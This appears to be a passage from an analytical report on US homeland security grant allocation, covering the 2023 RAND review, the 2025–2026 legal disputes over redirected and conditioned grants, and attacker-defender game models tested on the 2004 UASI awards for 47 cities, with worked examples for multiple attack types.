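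DHS then obtained an outside review of the kind GAO had asked for, from a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula* (Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that FEMA applied the formula effectively, followed the programme's rules and responded to the concerns of states and cities. It also concluded that building the score from indexes limits its validity as a measure of terrorism risk. These indexes combine stand-ins for risk, such as population or the number of border crossings, with weights that someone has to choose. Nobody has estimated from attacks how much each one contributes.

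Mitch and colleagues add that the threat is now so varied that analysts struggle to say which places are more likely to be attacked, and that the vulnerability data may not cover all the targets terrorists now choose. Some of the data the law requires no longer have much to do with terrorism. They suggest that FEMA reconsider whether border data and the number of military personnel belong in the score.

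FEMA's 2023 version addresses only part of this. FEMA stopped combining the data into intermediate indexes, which it believed had diluted the influence of individual variables. The formula is still a weighted sum of proxies, so the main objection remains. The three border measures kept a combined weight of 24 percent within the vulnerability data, and the weight on military personnel rose from 4 to 5 percent. Mitch and colleagues had also recommended researching the trade-offs of measuring economic concentration before adding it to the formula, and the 2023 version includes it.

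The alternatives they suggest include equal shares for all and grants based on either an area's past attacks or its security capabilities. A formula based on capabilities would be closer to the game because it could account for what a city has already built. Grants based on past attacks, like any use of attack records, would send money to the places terrorists used to choose.

### Redirected grants in 2025

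In 2025 the dispute moved from the formula to whether DHS was following it. The department removed UASI from that year's funding notice, then restored it on August 1 with large cuts, according to *FY25 HSGP Application Updates and Allocations* (Cal OES, 2025), a memo from California's emergency services office. *NYC to face $64-million cut in security funds from Trump administration* (Rozen, 2025) reports a $64 million cut for New York and a 44 percent cut for the Washington area. DHS explained the cuts by saying that attacks had shifted from large, coordinated operations like those of September 11 to smaller, simpler ones that threaten crowded public places.

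That reason could justify spreading money more widely, since small attacks can happen anywhere. But New York and Washington also have many crowded places, and the department raised both cities' grants again in 2026.

A second change followed on September 27, 2025, when FEMA sent out the awards. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Protects Critical Homeland Security Funding from Politically Motivated Cut* (2026), the states that later sued over them received $250 million, 49 percent less than FEMA had announced. Illinois lost 69 percent and New York 79 percent. FEMA gave the money it cut to other states. These percentages cover the whole Homeland Security Grant Program, of which UASI is the largest part.

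The states argued that the department was punishing them for declining to help enforce federal immigration law. Courthouse News describes a FEMA memo that recommended giving the legal minimum to "sanctuary jurisdictions", places that limit their help with immigration enforcement. The department did not define the term or explain how it had calculated the new amounts. It reduced some budget items from millions of dollars to one dollar.

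On December 22, 2025, Judge Mary McElroy of the federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the reallocation was unlawful because it was arbitrary. She did not trust the department to recalculate the awards in good faith, so she ordered it to pay the amounts in the August notice. According to the complaint by the California Attorney General and the other plaintiffs, those amounts were already $120 million below the previous year's. The government appealed and then dropped the appeal, which ended the case.

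The episode makes 2025 a poor year for comparing the grants with a model. DHS announced one division in August, awarded another in September and had to return to the first in December. A Stackelberg defender commits to one split, but nobody outside the department could have known in the autumn which split would hold. The September figures also reflected immigration policy, so a gap between them and a model's answer would not show how the government judged the risk of terrorism.

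### Election conditions in 2026

In June 2026 DHS attached a condition to the grants under which it would hold back 20 percent of each award until the recipient proved it had met five election requirements. These were a plan to replace machines that count votes by bar code or QR code with hand-marked paper ballots, a manual audit of 5 percent of ballots, a check that the number of voters matched the number of ballots, citizenship checks on registered voters, and citizenship checks on election workers. For the New York area, 20 percent of the UASI grant is $28.5 million. DHS separately required recipients to spend at least 3 percent of the money on election security and 10 percent on border enforcement.

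If every city had refused the election terms, each would have lost the same proportion of its grant. If only some had refused, the money available to each city would have depended partly on how its state runs elections.

Nashville, Columbus, and the Texas counties of Harris, Dallas, Travis and El Paso sued on August 17, according to *Protecting public safety and the integrity of U.S. elections from federal attacks* (2026), a page by Protect Democracy, one of the groups that represent them. In a separate suit, Massachusetts and other states calculated that the government would hold back at least $148 million of the more than $740 million it had allocated to them, and also challenged the immigration conditions on the grants.

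On September 28, 2026, two days before the department's deadline for making the awards, Judge Amir Ali of the federal court in Washington ruled for the local governments and blocked the election conditions (Reuters, *Judge blocks Trump from tying anti-terrorism grants to election changes*, 2026). According to Levy's *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states* (2026), Ali held that Congress had not authorised the agencies to add such conditions and that the conditions were not related closely enough to the purpose of the grants.

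## Forty-seven US cities and 675 million dollars: the model with one type of attack

In 2004 DHS divided $675 million among 50 cities through UASI. Researchers have tested the basic game on that year's grants because estimates of the losses terrorism might cause in the same cities appeared a year later.

Three papers developed the game and applied it to these cities. Powell's 2007 paper on limited resources gave a method for finding the defender's best split among independent sites when an attacker chooses which one to hit. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Defense of Targets* (Bier, Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2008) added data and valued targets in four ways (expected property damage, expected deaths, airports and bridges). It also varied λ and the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker wants. Each measure gave a different best split, and λ had a large effect. Shan and Zhuang used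 the same data on property losses, set the budget at the 2004 total, and allowed for an attacker who may ignore the defences. Their results for a fully strategic attacker can be compared directly with the real grants.

### Where the loss figures come from

The loss estimates come from *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), which Henry Willis and three colleagues wrote for RAND. They used a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS) built for insurers. The model simulates 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a small nuclear weapon, and estimates the damage to buildings and their contents and the cost of interrupted business. RAND merged a few neighbouring cities, such as Los Angeles and Long Beach, which left 47 urban areas.

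New York's figure is $413 million, more than half of the $782 million total. Chicago follows with $115 million, San Francisco with 57, Washington with 36, Los Angeles with 34 and Philadelphia with 21. Baton Rouge and Fresno have the lowest figures, at $0.2 million each. The top five areas account for 84 percent of the total. RMS reports a similar concentration for the whole country, with more than 75 percent of the expected annual loss in the same five areas.

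### Solving the game for 47 cities

As in the two-city example, the best split leaves every defended city with the same expected loss W, and a city worth less than W gets nothing. Any other split takes money from at least one defended city, whose loss then rises above W. In logarithms, the rule for W with m defended cities is

ln W = (sum of ln v_i over the defended cities − λC) / m

Each round of the calculation drops the cities worth less than W. This raises W, so a city that drops out never comes back.

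Shan and Zhuang use λ = 0.01 per million dollars as an illustration, which means that each extra million removes about 1 percent of the remaining chance that an attack succeeds. With a budget of 675, λC is 6.75, and the calculation takes five rounds:

| Cities still in | Sum of ln v_i | W ($ million) | Cities worth less than W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 42.45 | 2.14 | 25 |
| 22 | 47.91 | 6.49 | 12 |
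| 10 | 34.14 | 15.48 | 3 (Houston, Newark, Seattle) |
| 7 | 27.86 | 20.39 | 1 (Boston) |
| 6 | 24.97 | 20.82 | none |

Six of the 47 cities get money. New York's share is (ln 413 − ln 20.82) / 0.01, or about $299 million. Chicago gets $171 million, San Francisco $101 million, Washington $55 million, Los Angeles $49 million and Philadelphia just under $1 million. A companion paper, *Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocation* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013), reports the same solution.

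The cutoff is sharp. Philadelphia's loss without a grant is 21, barely above the common loss of 20.8, so a very small grant lowers it to that level. Boston's is 18, so even without a grant it is less attractive to an attacker than New York is with $299 million.

### The actual grants in the same formula

Shan and Zhuang list the 2004 grants beside the loss figures but do not calculate the loss that would remain under those grants. The last column below adds this loss, calculated by putting each grant into their formula with λ = 0.01.

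| Urban area | Loss figure | Model's split | 2004 grant | Loss left by model's split | Loss left by 2004 grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 298.8 | 47.0 | 20.8 | 258.1 |
| Chicago | 115 | 170.9 | 34.1 | 20.8 | 81.7 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 100.7 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 43.7 |
| Washington | 36 | 54.8 | 29.3 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
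| Boston | 18 | 0 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Houston | 11 | 0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Each of the other 39 | 7.3 or less | 0 | 6.3 to 25.4 | 7.3 or less | 6.3 or less |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

An attacker who saw the 2004 grants would choose New York, where the expected loss is $258 million, about twelve times the loss under the model's split. About 70 percent of the money went to the 41 areas that get nothing in the model.

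If DHS had given New York its $47 million and kept the other $628 million, the attacker would still have chosen New York and the expected loss would still have been $258 million. Even with no grant, Chicago would have been less than half as attractive. So at this value of λ, the rest of the programme adds no protection against an attacker who sees the whole split and goes for the largest loss. This conclusion depends on that assumption about the attacker. The model leaves out someone who lives near Houston and wants to bomb something there, although the Houston grant might stop that attack.

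The grants were spread out because, as RAND found, they followed population. On average, a city's share of the money differed from its share of the population by 0.6 percentage points. New York had 7.6 percent of the 47 areas' residents and got 7 percent of the money, but it had 53 percent of the estimated property loss.

### What it costs to give every city something

A government may want to give every city some protection whatever the attacker prefers. In the companion paper, Shan and Zhuang reserve part of the budget to split equally among the cities, and the defender divides the rest as in the game. They chose reserves of 40 and 20 percent to match a federal rule that guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of certain grants, a share that fell to 0.375 percent in 2008.

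With λ = 0.01, the worst loss is $20.8 million with no reserve, $26.5 million with a 20 percent reserve and $34.1 million with a 40 percent reserve. If the defender splits the whole budget equally, each area gets $14.4 million and the worst loss is $358 million. Reserving the first 40 percent of the budget therefore adds $13.3 million to the worst loss, while reserving the other 60 percent adds about $324 million. One reason the first increase is so small is that the big cities also get equal shares of the reserve, and the defender can make up most of the difference with the remaining money.

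By this measure, the 2004 grants were close to an equal split. They leave the same worst loss as a budget with a 95 percent reserve.

The companion paper also tests reserves based on population, population density and target value. A reserve in proportion to target value raises the loss least. If the defender divided the whole $675 million that way, New York would get $356 million and the worst loss would be about $43 million, in Chicago. That loss is twice the lowest possible but a sixth of the loss under the real grants. The defender would not need to know λ to divide the money this way.

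### How the answer changes with λ

All of this assumes that λ is 0.01. Shan and Zhuang also solve the game for 0.05 and 1, and the companion paper adds 0.001. The row for 0.16 and the losses under the 2004 grants come from further calculations with the same formula.

| λ per $ million | Chance of success removed by the first million | Cities defended | New York's money ($ million) | Worst loss, model's split | Worst loss, 2004 grants |
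|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 675 | $210 million | $394 million (New York) |
| 0.01 | 1% | 6 | 299 | $20.8 million | $258 million (New York) |
| 0.05 | 5% | 25 | 107 | $1.9 million | $39 million (New York) |
| 0.16 | 15% | 45 | 46 | $250,000 | $1.1 million (Oakland) |
| 1 | 63% | 47 | 19 | $1.43 | $1,550 (Oakland) |

When defence is weak, the defender needs the whole budget to make New York a less attractive target, but when it is strong, a modest sum is enough and the defender can protect other cities too. At λ = 1, New York gets $19 million and Fresno $12 million, although New York's loss figure is two thousand times larger. This last row can't be realistic, because if a million dollars removed 63 percent of the chance of a successful attack, the 2004 grants would have cut the worst expected loss in any American city to the price of a laptop.

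The row for 0.16 is the most relevant to the criticism of the grants. At that value the model gives New York almost exactly what it received, and the other large cities are not far off. Chicago would get $38 million (it received 34), San Francisco 34 (26), Washington 31 (29), Los Angeles 31 (40) and Philadelphia 28 (23). Shan and Zhuang write that their results tend to support critics who say that past grants neglected the most valuable targets, but this holds only if λ is well below 0.16. Defending the 2004 split with this model would require believing that a $20 million grant makes an attack 25 times less likely to succeed, which seems too large an effect for that sum in a city the size of Chicago.

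The shares of the budget depend on λ and C only through their product, so doubling λ has the same effect on the shares as doubling the budget. For an official choosing the shares, not knowing λ within a factor of ten is therefore like not knowing whether the budget is $200 million or $2 billion. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints*, which also uses data on US urban areas, similarly finds that when the attacker has a budget too, the most valuable target should get a larger share as the defender's budget shrinks.

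### Has anyone measured λ?

None of these papers estimates λ from data. Shan and Zhuang choose illustrative values, and in the companion paper they concede that a defender "may even never know how effective the security investments are". RAND said that neither the methods nor the data existed to judge how effective the available measures were, and it recommended that DHS fund research on the question. Until that research was done, RAND considered dividing the money roughly in proportion to risk the next best approach.

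The airport measures of 1973 allow a rough guess at λ for hijacking. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackers' chance of success fell from 30 to 5 percent, and Landes put the cost of screening at $270 million over nearly four years. If screening caused the whole fall, λ was ln 6 / 270, or about 0.007 per million 1974 dollars. Using one year's spending instead of the total gives about 0.025. Neither number applies to a city, because the money protected airports across the whole country against one type of attack, and the other measures of 1973 probably helped. Still, both are far below 0.16.

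The gap between 0.007 and 0.025 also points to a problem with the definition of λ. The model does not include time, so it is unclear whether a million dollars buys one year of protection or ten. A bomb robot lasts for years, whereas police overtime protects a city only while the officers are on duty. RAND's loss figures are annual, and cities have three years to spend a UASI grant.

Shan and Zhuang also use the same λ for every city, though their general model allows it to vary. RAND gives a hypothetical case in which New York faces more risk than Des Moines but the available measures are more cost-effective in Des Moines, so dividing the money in proportion to risk would be a mistake. In the game, a city can get more money when spending there is less effective. If λ is 0.005 in New York, perhaps because the city has more places to guard, and 0.01 everywhere else, New York's allocation rises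 from $299 million to $498 million. The attacker goes where the loss is largest, so the defender has to keep spending on New York until the loss there is no larger than in the next city, and that now takes more money. The worst loss rises to $34 million.

### Whether the loss figures already include the threat

In the companion paper, Shan and Zhuang describe the RAND figures as potential damage from a successful attack, which is what the game requires. But a footnote on the same page quotes RAND's description, "expected annual consequences", which is a different quantity. RAND defines risk much as DHS does, and its table gives the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

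The loss figures in the table already include threat. RAND ran the RMS model under three outlooks, which differ in how likely experts thought attacks were, who might carry them out and whether they might use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jersey City's expected property loss is $0.2 million under the reduced outlook, $4.4 million under the standard one and $9.1 million under the enhanced one, although its buildings are the same in all three. The figures are also small for a model that RMS built for attacks that could cost over $1 billion, kill more than 100 people, injure more than 500 or do massive symbolic damage. A typical figure of $2 million for a whole city makes sense only as an average that includes many years without an attack.

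The effect on the split depends on how much the threat differs from city to city. If every city had the same annual chance of attack, the error would not change the best split, which does not depend on the overall probability of an attack. But the RMS model relies on expert judgement about which targets terrorists prefer, and this raises the figures for the cities that experts consider likely targets. The attacker in the game then chooses the city with the largest figure, so the preference counts twice.

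Suppose a successful attack would cost $1 billion in either of two cities, A and B. Experts put the annual chance of a successful attack at 10 percent in A and 1 percent in B, so the expected annual losses are $100 million and $10 million. A defender who uses these expected losses as the target values, with λ at 0.05 and a budget of $40 million, gives everything to A. The attacker then strikes B, which has no protection, and the defender loses $1 billion. An even split would have cut the expected loss to $368 million. The defender has unknowingly relied on a fixed forecast of the attacker's choice, because the expected losses already include the experts' probabilities.

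RAND's table does not separate the probability of attack from the damage, so nobody can correct the 47 figures taken from it. If, for example, the experts thought an attack on New York four times as likely as an attack on any other city, its figure should be 103 instead of 413 relative to the rest. With λ at 0.01, New York would then get $182 million, less than Chicago's $193 million, and Boston would become the seventh defended city. The dollar amounts in the earlier tables, such as the $258 million left in New York, are neither the damage from one attack nor a true annual average, so comparing two splits of the budget is more informative than either amount alone.

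Including vulnerability in the figures is less of a problem. The RMS model accounts for existing security measures, and UASI grants add to those, so it is reasonable to start from the vulnerability before the grant. However, RMS also adjusts for the way security at one target can deflect attacks to another, which the game is already supposed to calculate.

### How much errors in the figures matter

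RAND considered its estimates very uncertain. In one set of simulations, it let each city's true risk differ from the estimate by up to a factor of ten in either direction, and New York's share of the total ranged from 3 to 96 percent. RAND also left out the indirect economic effects of an attack, which it said might be the larger part of the loss. The RMS list of attacks does not include suicide bombers.

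The logarithm in the formula for c_i reduces the effect of such errors on the allocations. If New York's true figure were half of 413, its allocation would fall by $58 million, from 299 to 241. With λ at 0.05, the same error would change it by only about $13 million, so errors in target values matter most when defence spending is least effective. Errors that affect all cities alike hardly matter. New York receives $305 million under the reduced outlook, where its expected loss is 265, and $289 million under the enhanced outlook, where its expected loss is 550.

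A change from property to lives has a larger effect on some cities. Under RAND's standard outlook, the expected annual deaths are 304 in New York, 54 in Chicago, 29 in Washington, 24 in San Francisco, 17 in Los Angeles, 12 in Boston, and 9 each in Philadelphia and Houston. Using these as target values, again with λ at 0.01, gives a new split:

| Urban area | Split by property loss ($ million) | Split by deaths ($ million) |
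|---|---|---|
| New York | 299 | 325 |
| Chicago | 171 | 152 |
| San Francisco | 101 | 71 |
| Washington | 55 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 49 | 36 |
| Philadelphia | 1 | 0 |
| Boston | 0 | 1 |

Washington gains almost two thirds and San Francisco loses nearly a third, but the same five cities get almost all the money. RAND notes that deaths, injuries and property losses are closely correlated in the RMS results, so this is a mild test. Airports and bridges, which Bier and colleagues also used, are less direct measures of loss and may not follow the same pattern.

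A defender might also be wrong about which measure the attacker cares about. Suppose the defender uses the property split and the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. The attacker would choose Washington, and the expected loss would be 16.8 deaths, compared with 11.8 if the defender had used the split by deaths. Under the 2004 grants, the same attacker would choose New York, and the expected loss would be 190 deaths. With λ at 0.01, choosing the wrong measure adds far fewer expected deaths than spreading the money as widely as DHS did.

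## Seven attack types in one model

The game for 47 cities uses a single λ, which assumes that a million dollars of security works equally well against a bomb, a gunman and a hijacker. The metal detectors of 1973 did far more against hijackers than against kidnappers, and some attackers seem to have switched methods. In *Modeling a Multi-target Attacker-defender Game with Multiple Attack Types*, Zhang and Zhuang (2019) built a game in which the attacker chooses a method as well as a target.

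The attacker in Zhang and Zhuang's model can choose any of the GTD's seven attack types. The probability of success, the consequences and the effectiveness of defence can differ by type. As before, the defender moves first, and here it aims to minimise the total expected loss. Zhang and Zhuang estimated the parameters from data on past terrorism and past defensive spending. They then compared their model's allocation with that of a model with a single attack type and with the historical UASI grants.

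Their own split led to a lower expected loss than either of the others. They also ran sensitivity analyses, which change the parameters to see how much the result changes. They found that the cost-effectiveness of defence against hijacking and against bombing was critical to reducing the loss. The paper's abstract gives no figures for these results.

The basic game can include attack types with one small change. This simple version helps explain how results like these arise and what they depend on. Its formulas and numbers below do not come from Zhang and Zhuang.

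### Two cities and two attack types

Let v_ik be the loss if an attack of type k succeeds in city i, and let λ_k be the cost-effectiveness of defence against that type. The defender still chooses only how much to spend in each city, c_i. An attack of type k on city i causes an expected loss of

v_ik exp(−λ_k c_i)

The attacker chooses the city and attack type with the largest expected loss. With 47 cities and seven types, there are 329 combinations, and the defender splits the budget to make the largest expected loss among them as small as possible. If an attack type often fails even against undefended cities, v_ik can be the loss from a successful attack times the chance of success without defence, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

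In an invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the budget is 60. A successful bombing costs 100 in city A and 60 in city B, and a successful armed assault costs 40 in A and 24 in B. λ is 0.05 for bombing and 0.01 for armed assault, perhaps because barriers and searches stop bombs better than they stop gunmen.

| Split (A, B) | Bombing in A | Armed assault in A | Bombing in B | Armed assault in B | Attacker's choice |
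|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 | Bombing in A |
| 30 and 30 (even) | 22.3 | 29.6 | 13.4 | 17.8 | Armed assault in A |
| 35.1 and 24.9 (best against bombing alone) | 17.3 | 28.2 | 17.3 | 18.7 | Armed assault in A |
| 43.2 and 16.8 (best against both) | 11.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 20.3 | Armed assault in A or bombing in B |

A defender who considers only bombing spends 35.1 on A and 24.9 on B and expects a loss of 17.3 wherever the attacker strikes. The attacker instead chooses an armed assault in A, which does more damage than a bombing in either city and causes a loss of 28.2. A defender who considers both types spends 43.2 on A and 16.8 on B, and the loss is 26.0. Considering armed assault therefore reduces the loss by 2.2, or about 8 percent, although the first defender underestimated the loss by 10.9.

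In each city, bombing is more damaging than armed assault until spending there reaches 22.9 (ln 2.5 / 0.04), beyond which the reverse is true. The best split puts city A above this level and city B below it, so the attacker is indifferent between armed assault in city A and bombing in city B.

The same procedure solves the game for any number of cities and types. It starts with a trial value W for the worst loss. To bring the loss from type k down to W, city i must spend (ln v_ik − ln W) / λ_k. The same money counts against every type, so the city needs only the largest of these amounts. W must rise if the total for all cities is over the budget, and it can fall if money is left. With W at 26, city A needs 26.9 against bombing and 43.1 against armed assault, so it gets 43.1. City B needs 16.7 against bombing and nothing against armed assault. The total of 59.8 is just under the budget, so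 W can fall very slightly.

At the solution, no option does more damage than W, and every city that gets money has at least one attack type that does exactly W. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* solves its own game with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard rules for a best choice under constraints. In the two-city example, these conditions also give a weight to each of the attacker's tied best options. The weights add up to one, and weight times λ is the same for each tied option, so armed assault in A has a weight of five-sixths and bombing in B has a weight of one-sixth. If both sides moved at the same time, the attacker would choose each option with a probability equal to its weight.

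### A second attack type in the 47 cities

A second attack type can matter much more when cities differ widely in value. This example treats RAND's published property losses for 47 urban areas as the losses from bombing, with λ at 0.05. Every city also has a second attack type with 40 percent of that loss and a λ of 0.01, as in the two-city example. The model divides the 2004 budget of $675 million. RAND's figures combine 37 kinds of attack, and nobody has estimated the 40 percent, so only the pattern of the results matters.

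| Split | New York's money | Worst loss, bombing only | Worst loss, both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2004 grants | 47 | 39 | 103 |
| Best split against bombing alone | 107 | 1.9 | 57 |
| Best split against both types | 292 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

A defender who considers only bombing protects 25 cities and thinks the worst possible loss is $1.9 million. The attacker then uses the second type of attack in New York, where the expected loss is $57 million. A defender who considers both types protects only eight cities and gives New York $292 million, close to the $299 million it would get if λ were 0.01 for every type. The amount each of the five richest cities gets depends entirely on the type that defence handles worst, while the amounts for Philadelphia, Boston and Houston, between $4 million and $17 million each, depend on bombing.

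As in Zhang and Zhuang's result, the historical grants and the single-type split both do worse in the last column than the split that counts several types. But the size of the gaps comes from the invented figures for the second type. If the second λ were also 0.05, the second type would never be the attacker's best choice, and counting it would change nothing.

### Money that works against only one type

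So far, every dollar spent in a city has helped defend against every attack type there, though to different degrees. Police patrols come close to this. Explosives detectors work against bombs but not gunmen, and the metal detectors of 1973 protected aircraft but not embassies.

If the defender has to assign each dollar to one attack type, every combination of city and type becomes a separate target, and the solution for the basic game applies to these combinations. In the two-city example, the defender then spends 23.1 against bombing in A, 24.0 against armed assault in A and 12.9 against bombing in B. The loss rises from 26.0 to 31.5 because the defender now has to pay for two defences in city A where one would have served both purposes. City A gets 47.1 in total, close to the 43.2 it got before, so the restriction changes the division between cities much less than it changes the loss.

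Specialised defences may still be worth buying if they work better for the money. In this example they would need a λ about 45 percent higher against each type to match general defences.

The defender does worst by putting the whole budget into specialised defences against bombing. The first 26.4 million brings the loss from bombing in both cities down to 40. After that, the attacker does better with an armed assault in A. The government could truthfully report that bombings had become much less likely to succeed, but the remaining 33.6 million would not have made its citizens any safer.

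Governments may have political reasons to make this mistake. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can spend on measures against particular tactics, which voters can see, or on general measures, which they cannot. In this model, when the interests of voters and the government diverge and terrorists can switch between modes of attack, the government does best politically by spending more on the visible measures than would maximise security.

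General measures include much of what Bandyopadhyay and Sandler call proactive counterterrorism, such as infiltrating groups and gathering intelligence. An informant can reveal a planned kidnapping as well as a planned bombing. But some proactive measures are not general, such as destroying a bomb factory, which mainly reduces bombings. Secret measures such as infiltration fit the Stackelberg game less well, because the attacker in the game can see what the defender has bought.

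### Why some attack types matter more than others

The weights on the attacker's tied options help to explain Zhang and Zhuang's finding about hijacking and bombing. In the simple version, a 1 percent improvement in λ_k reduces the worst loss by about

0.01 × W × λ_k × (sum over cities of q_ik c_i)

where q_ik is the weight on type k in city i. A type therefore matters when the attacker would use it in cities where the defender already spends a lot. If the attacker would never use a type, its weight is zero, and a slightly better defence against it saves nothing.

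In the two-city example, improving the defences against armed assault reduces the loss more than improving those against bombing, even though a bombing does two and a half times as much damage. Raising λ for armed assault by a fifth, from 0.01 to 0.012, lowers the loss from 26.0 to 24.2. Raising λ for bombing by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.06, lowers it only to 25.3.

Zhang and Zhuang's finding suggests that the attacker in their fitted model would choose hijacking or bombing in well-funded places, or would do so if the defences were somewhat weaker. The finding depends on the model's input estimates. It doesn't follow that a city should buy more protection against hijacking, because that depends on how much each extra dollar would achieve, and spending may already be past the point where more helps.

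A city's grant has little to do with defence against hijacking, because passengers at US airports go through federal screening whatever their city receives from UASI. The screening that could stop an attack may also be in a different city from the target. On September 11, 2001, the hijackers boarded in Boston, Newark and at Dulles airport near Washington, and two of the aircraft hit New York. A model in which spending in city i protects only city i cannot represent this, so an estimate of λ for hijacking based on city grants would be hard to interpret.

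The GTD records more than 30,000 kidnappings and assassinations, but an attacker who always chose the city and attack type that cause the largest loss of life and property would seldom commit either. One kidnapping or assassination usually kills few people. People who commit these attacks want ransom, the release of prisoners or the death of a particular official, and what they gain is not proportional to the defender's loss. To predict these attacks, a model needs a second set of values for the attacker's gains, which adds 329 numbers for seven attack types and 47 cities.

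### A comparison that the model has to win

Zhang and Zhuang compare the three splits by expected loss under several attack types, which is the quantity their own split minimises. The defender could have chosen the UASI grants or the single-type split with the same budget, so neither can have a lower expected loss than Zhang and Zhuang's split unless the calculation contains an error. Their split would therefore have ranked first even if all the parameters were wrong.

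The table for the 47 cities has the same property. If only bombing is counted, the single-type split has the lower worst loss, $1.9 million against $8.9 million. If both types are counted, the two-type split has the lower worst loss, $8.9 million against $57 million. Only the size of the gap is useful to a government, and it depends on the parameters.

Whether the additional attack types help in practice therefore depends on how well the defender can estimate their parameters. In the two-city example, suppose the defender thinks λ for armed assault is 0.01 and allocates 43.2 and 16.8 to the two cities. If the true λ is 0.03, the attacker bombs B and the loss is 26.0. A defender who ignored armed assault would lose only 17.3. The simpler model does better once the true λ exceeds about 0.0123, which is less than a quarter above the estimate.

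In this example, the more complicated split can gain at most 2.2 over the simpler one and can lose up to 8.7, however wrong the estimate of λ is. With the 47 cities, the ranking is less sensitive to this error, because the single-type split does better only once the true λ reaches about 0.027, nearly three times the estimate. But published guesses at λ differ by far more than a factor of three.

A more demanding test would rely on data that weren't used to choose the split. Researchers could estimate the parameters from attacks up to a certain year, predict which cities and methods attackers would choose after that, and check whether the seven-type model predicts better than the one-type model. A model with more parameters can easily predict later attacks worse, even though it always fits the earlier ones at least as well.

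### Estimating the parameters for each attack type

In the most general case, 47 cities and seven attack types require 329 target values and seven values of λ. A researcher can use fewer parameters by assuming that the ratio of damage between any two cities is the same for every type, as in the two-city example, where any attack does 60 percent as much damage in B as in A. One number per city and one per type then determine all 329 target values. The assumption is reasonable for armed assault but poor for attacks on infrastructure, since a city with a large port or refinery has much more to lose from those than its size suggests.

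To estimate λ for one type, a researcher needs the success rate at two levels of spending. If the rate was s₀ at the lower level and s₁ at the higher one, and the difference in spending was x, then

λ_k = ln(s₀ / s₁) / x

Records of attacks usually give only s₁, the success rate under the defences that existed. Suppose 80 percent of attacks of some type succeeded in cities that had spent $15 million each. Then λ is 0.015 if every attack would have succeeded without the spending, and 0.008 if 90 percent would have. Attack records can't show which assumption is right. The estimate also depends on what counts as spending. A UASI grant is a small part of what a large city spends on its police, and if the true figure for defence were $150 million, λ would be ten times smaller.

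Bombings are common enough to give a fairly precise estimate of their success rate, but some other attack types are rare. If 800 of 1,000 bombings succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 77 to 82 percent, and λ in the example above lies between 0.013 and 0.017. If four of five hijackings succeeded, the rate is again 80 percent, but the interval runs from 28 to 99.5 percent, and λ could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.084, a factor of about 250. Hijacking is one of the rarest types in the GTD and one of the two for which Zhang and Zhuang found cost-effectiveness to be critical.

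The losses are harder still to estimate, because a few attacks cause most of the harm. The GTD ranks hijacking above most other types when an attack fits several, so it classes the September 11 attacks as hijackings. Suppose a country's record contains 20 hijackings, one of which killed 3,000 people while the rest killed nobody. The average is 150 deaths per hijacking, but without that one attack it is zero and hijacking drops out of the game. The record doesn't show whether a repeat is possible after everything governments have changed in aviation since 2001, so a researcher has to make that judgment.

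According to START's codebook, earlier versions of the GTD left the number of people injured in New York on 9/11 blank or unknown because a valid estimate was hard to make. Since June 2017 the database has included an estimate based on information from the 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund. A researcher who counts injuries as part of the loss would therefore get different values for hijacking from versions before and after that change.

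The GTD leaves out plots that never became attacks, which distorts comparisons between attack types. Suppose that over some period terrorists plan 20 bombings and 20 armed assaults. The police stop 12 of the bombings in advance, because they take longer to prepare, and 4 of the assaults. Of the remaining attacks, 6 of 8 bombings and 12 of 16 assaults succeed. Both types have a success rate of 75 percent in the database, but only 30 percent of the planned bombings succeeded, compared with 60 percent of the planned assaults.

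The omission also hides the value of police work. If a city hired more detectives, they stopped four of the remaining eight bomb plots, and three of the other four succeeded, the database would still show a success rate of 75 percent. A researcher who estimated λ from success rates would conclude that the detectives had achieved nothing. Their effect would appear in the number of attacks, which also changes for reasons unrelated to defence.

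Other researchers have collected the missing plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, part of a project that examined 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017, argues that a full picture of the threat has to include what adversaries planned as well as what they did. Adding such plots to the GTD would help compare attack types, but they cover only one ideology. Researchers would also have to decide how far a plan must go before it counts, since nobody knows how many of the plotters would have carried out their attacks.

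**Defences that already exist.** Every success rate in the record reflects the defences of its time. Hijackers' chance of success on flights from US airports fell from 30 to 5 percent after the screening measures of early 1973. The 5 percent figure is the right starting point for a government that intends to keep the screening and add to it, but it would badly mislead one considering whether to remove the screening to save money. An average over all years since 1970 would fall between the two figures and be wrong for both governments.

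Spending is also higher where the danger is greater. New York receives the largest grants because officials think it is the most likely target, and it may attract the most capable attackers. If their attacks succeed more often, a simple comparison between cities could make it look as though the grants make attacks more likely to succeed. The airport measures avoided this problem because they began everywhere at once, but there is no comparable event for most of the seven attack types.

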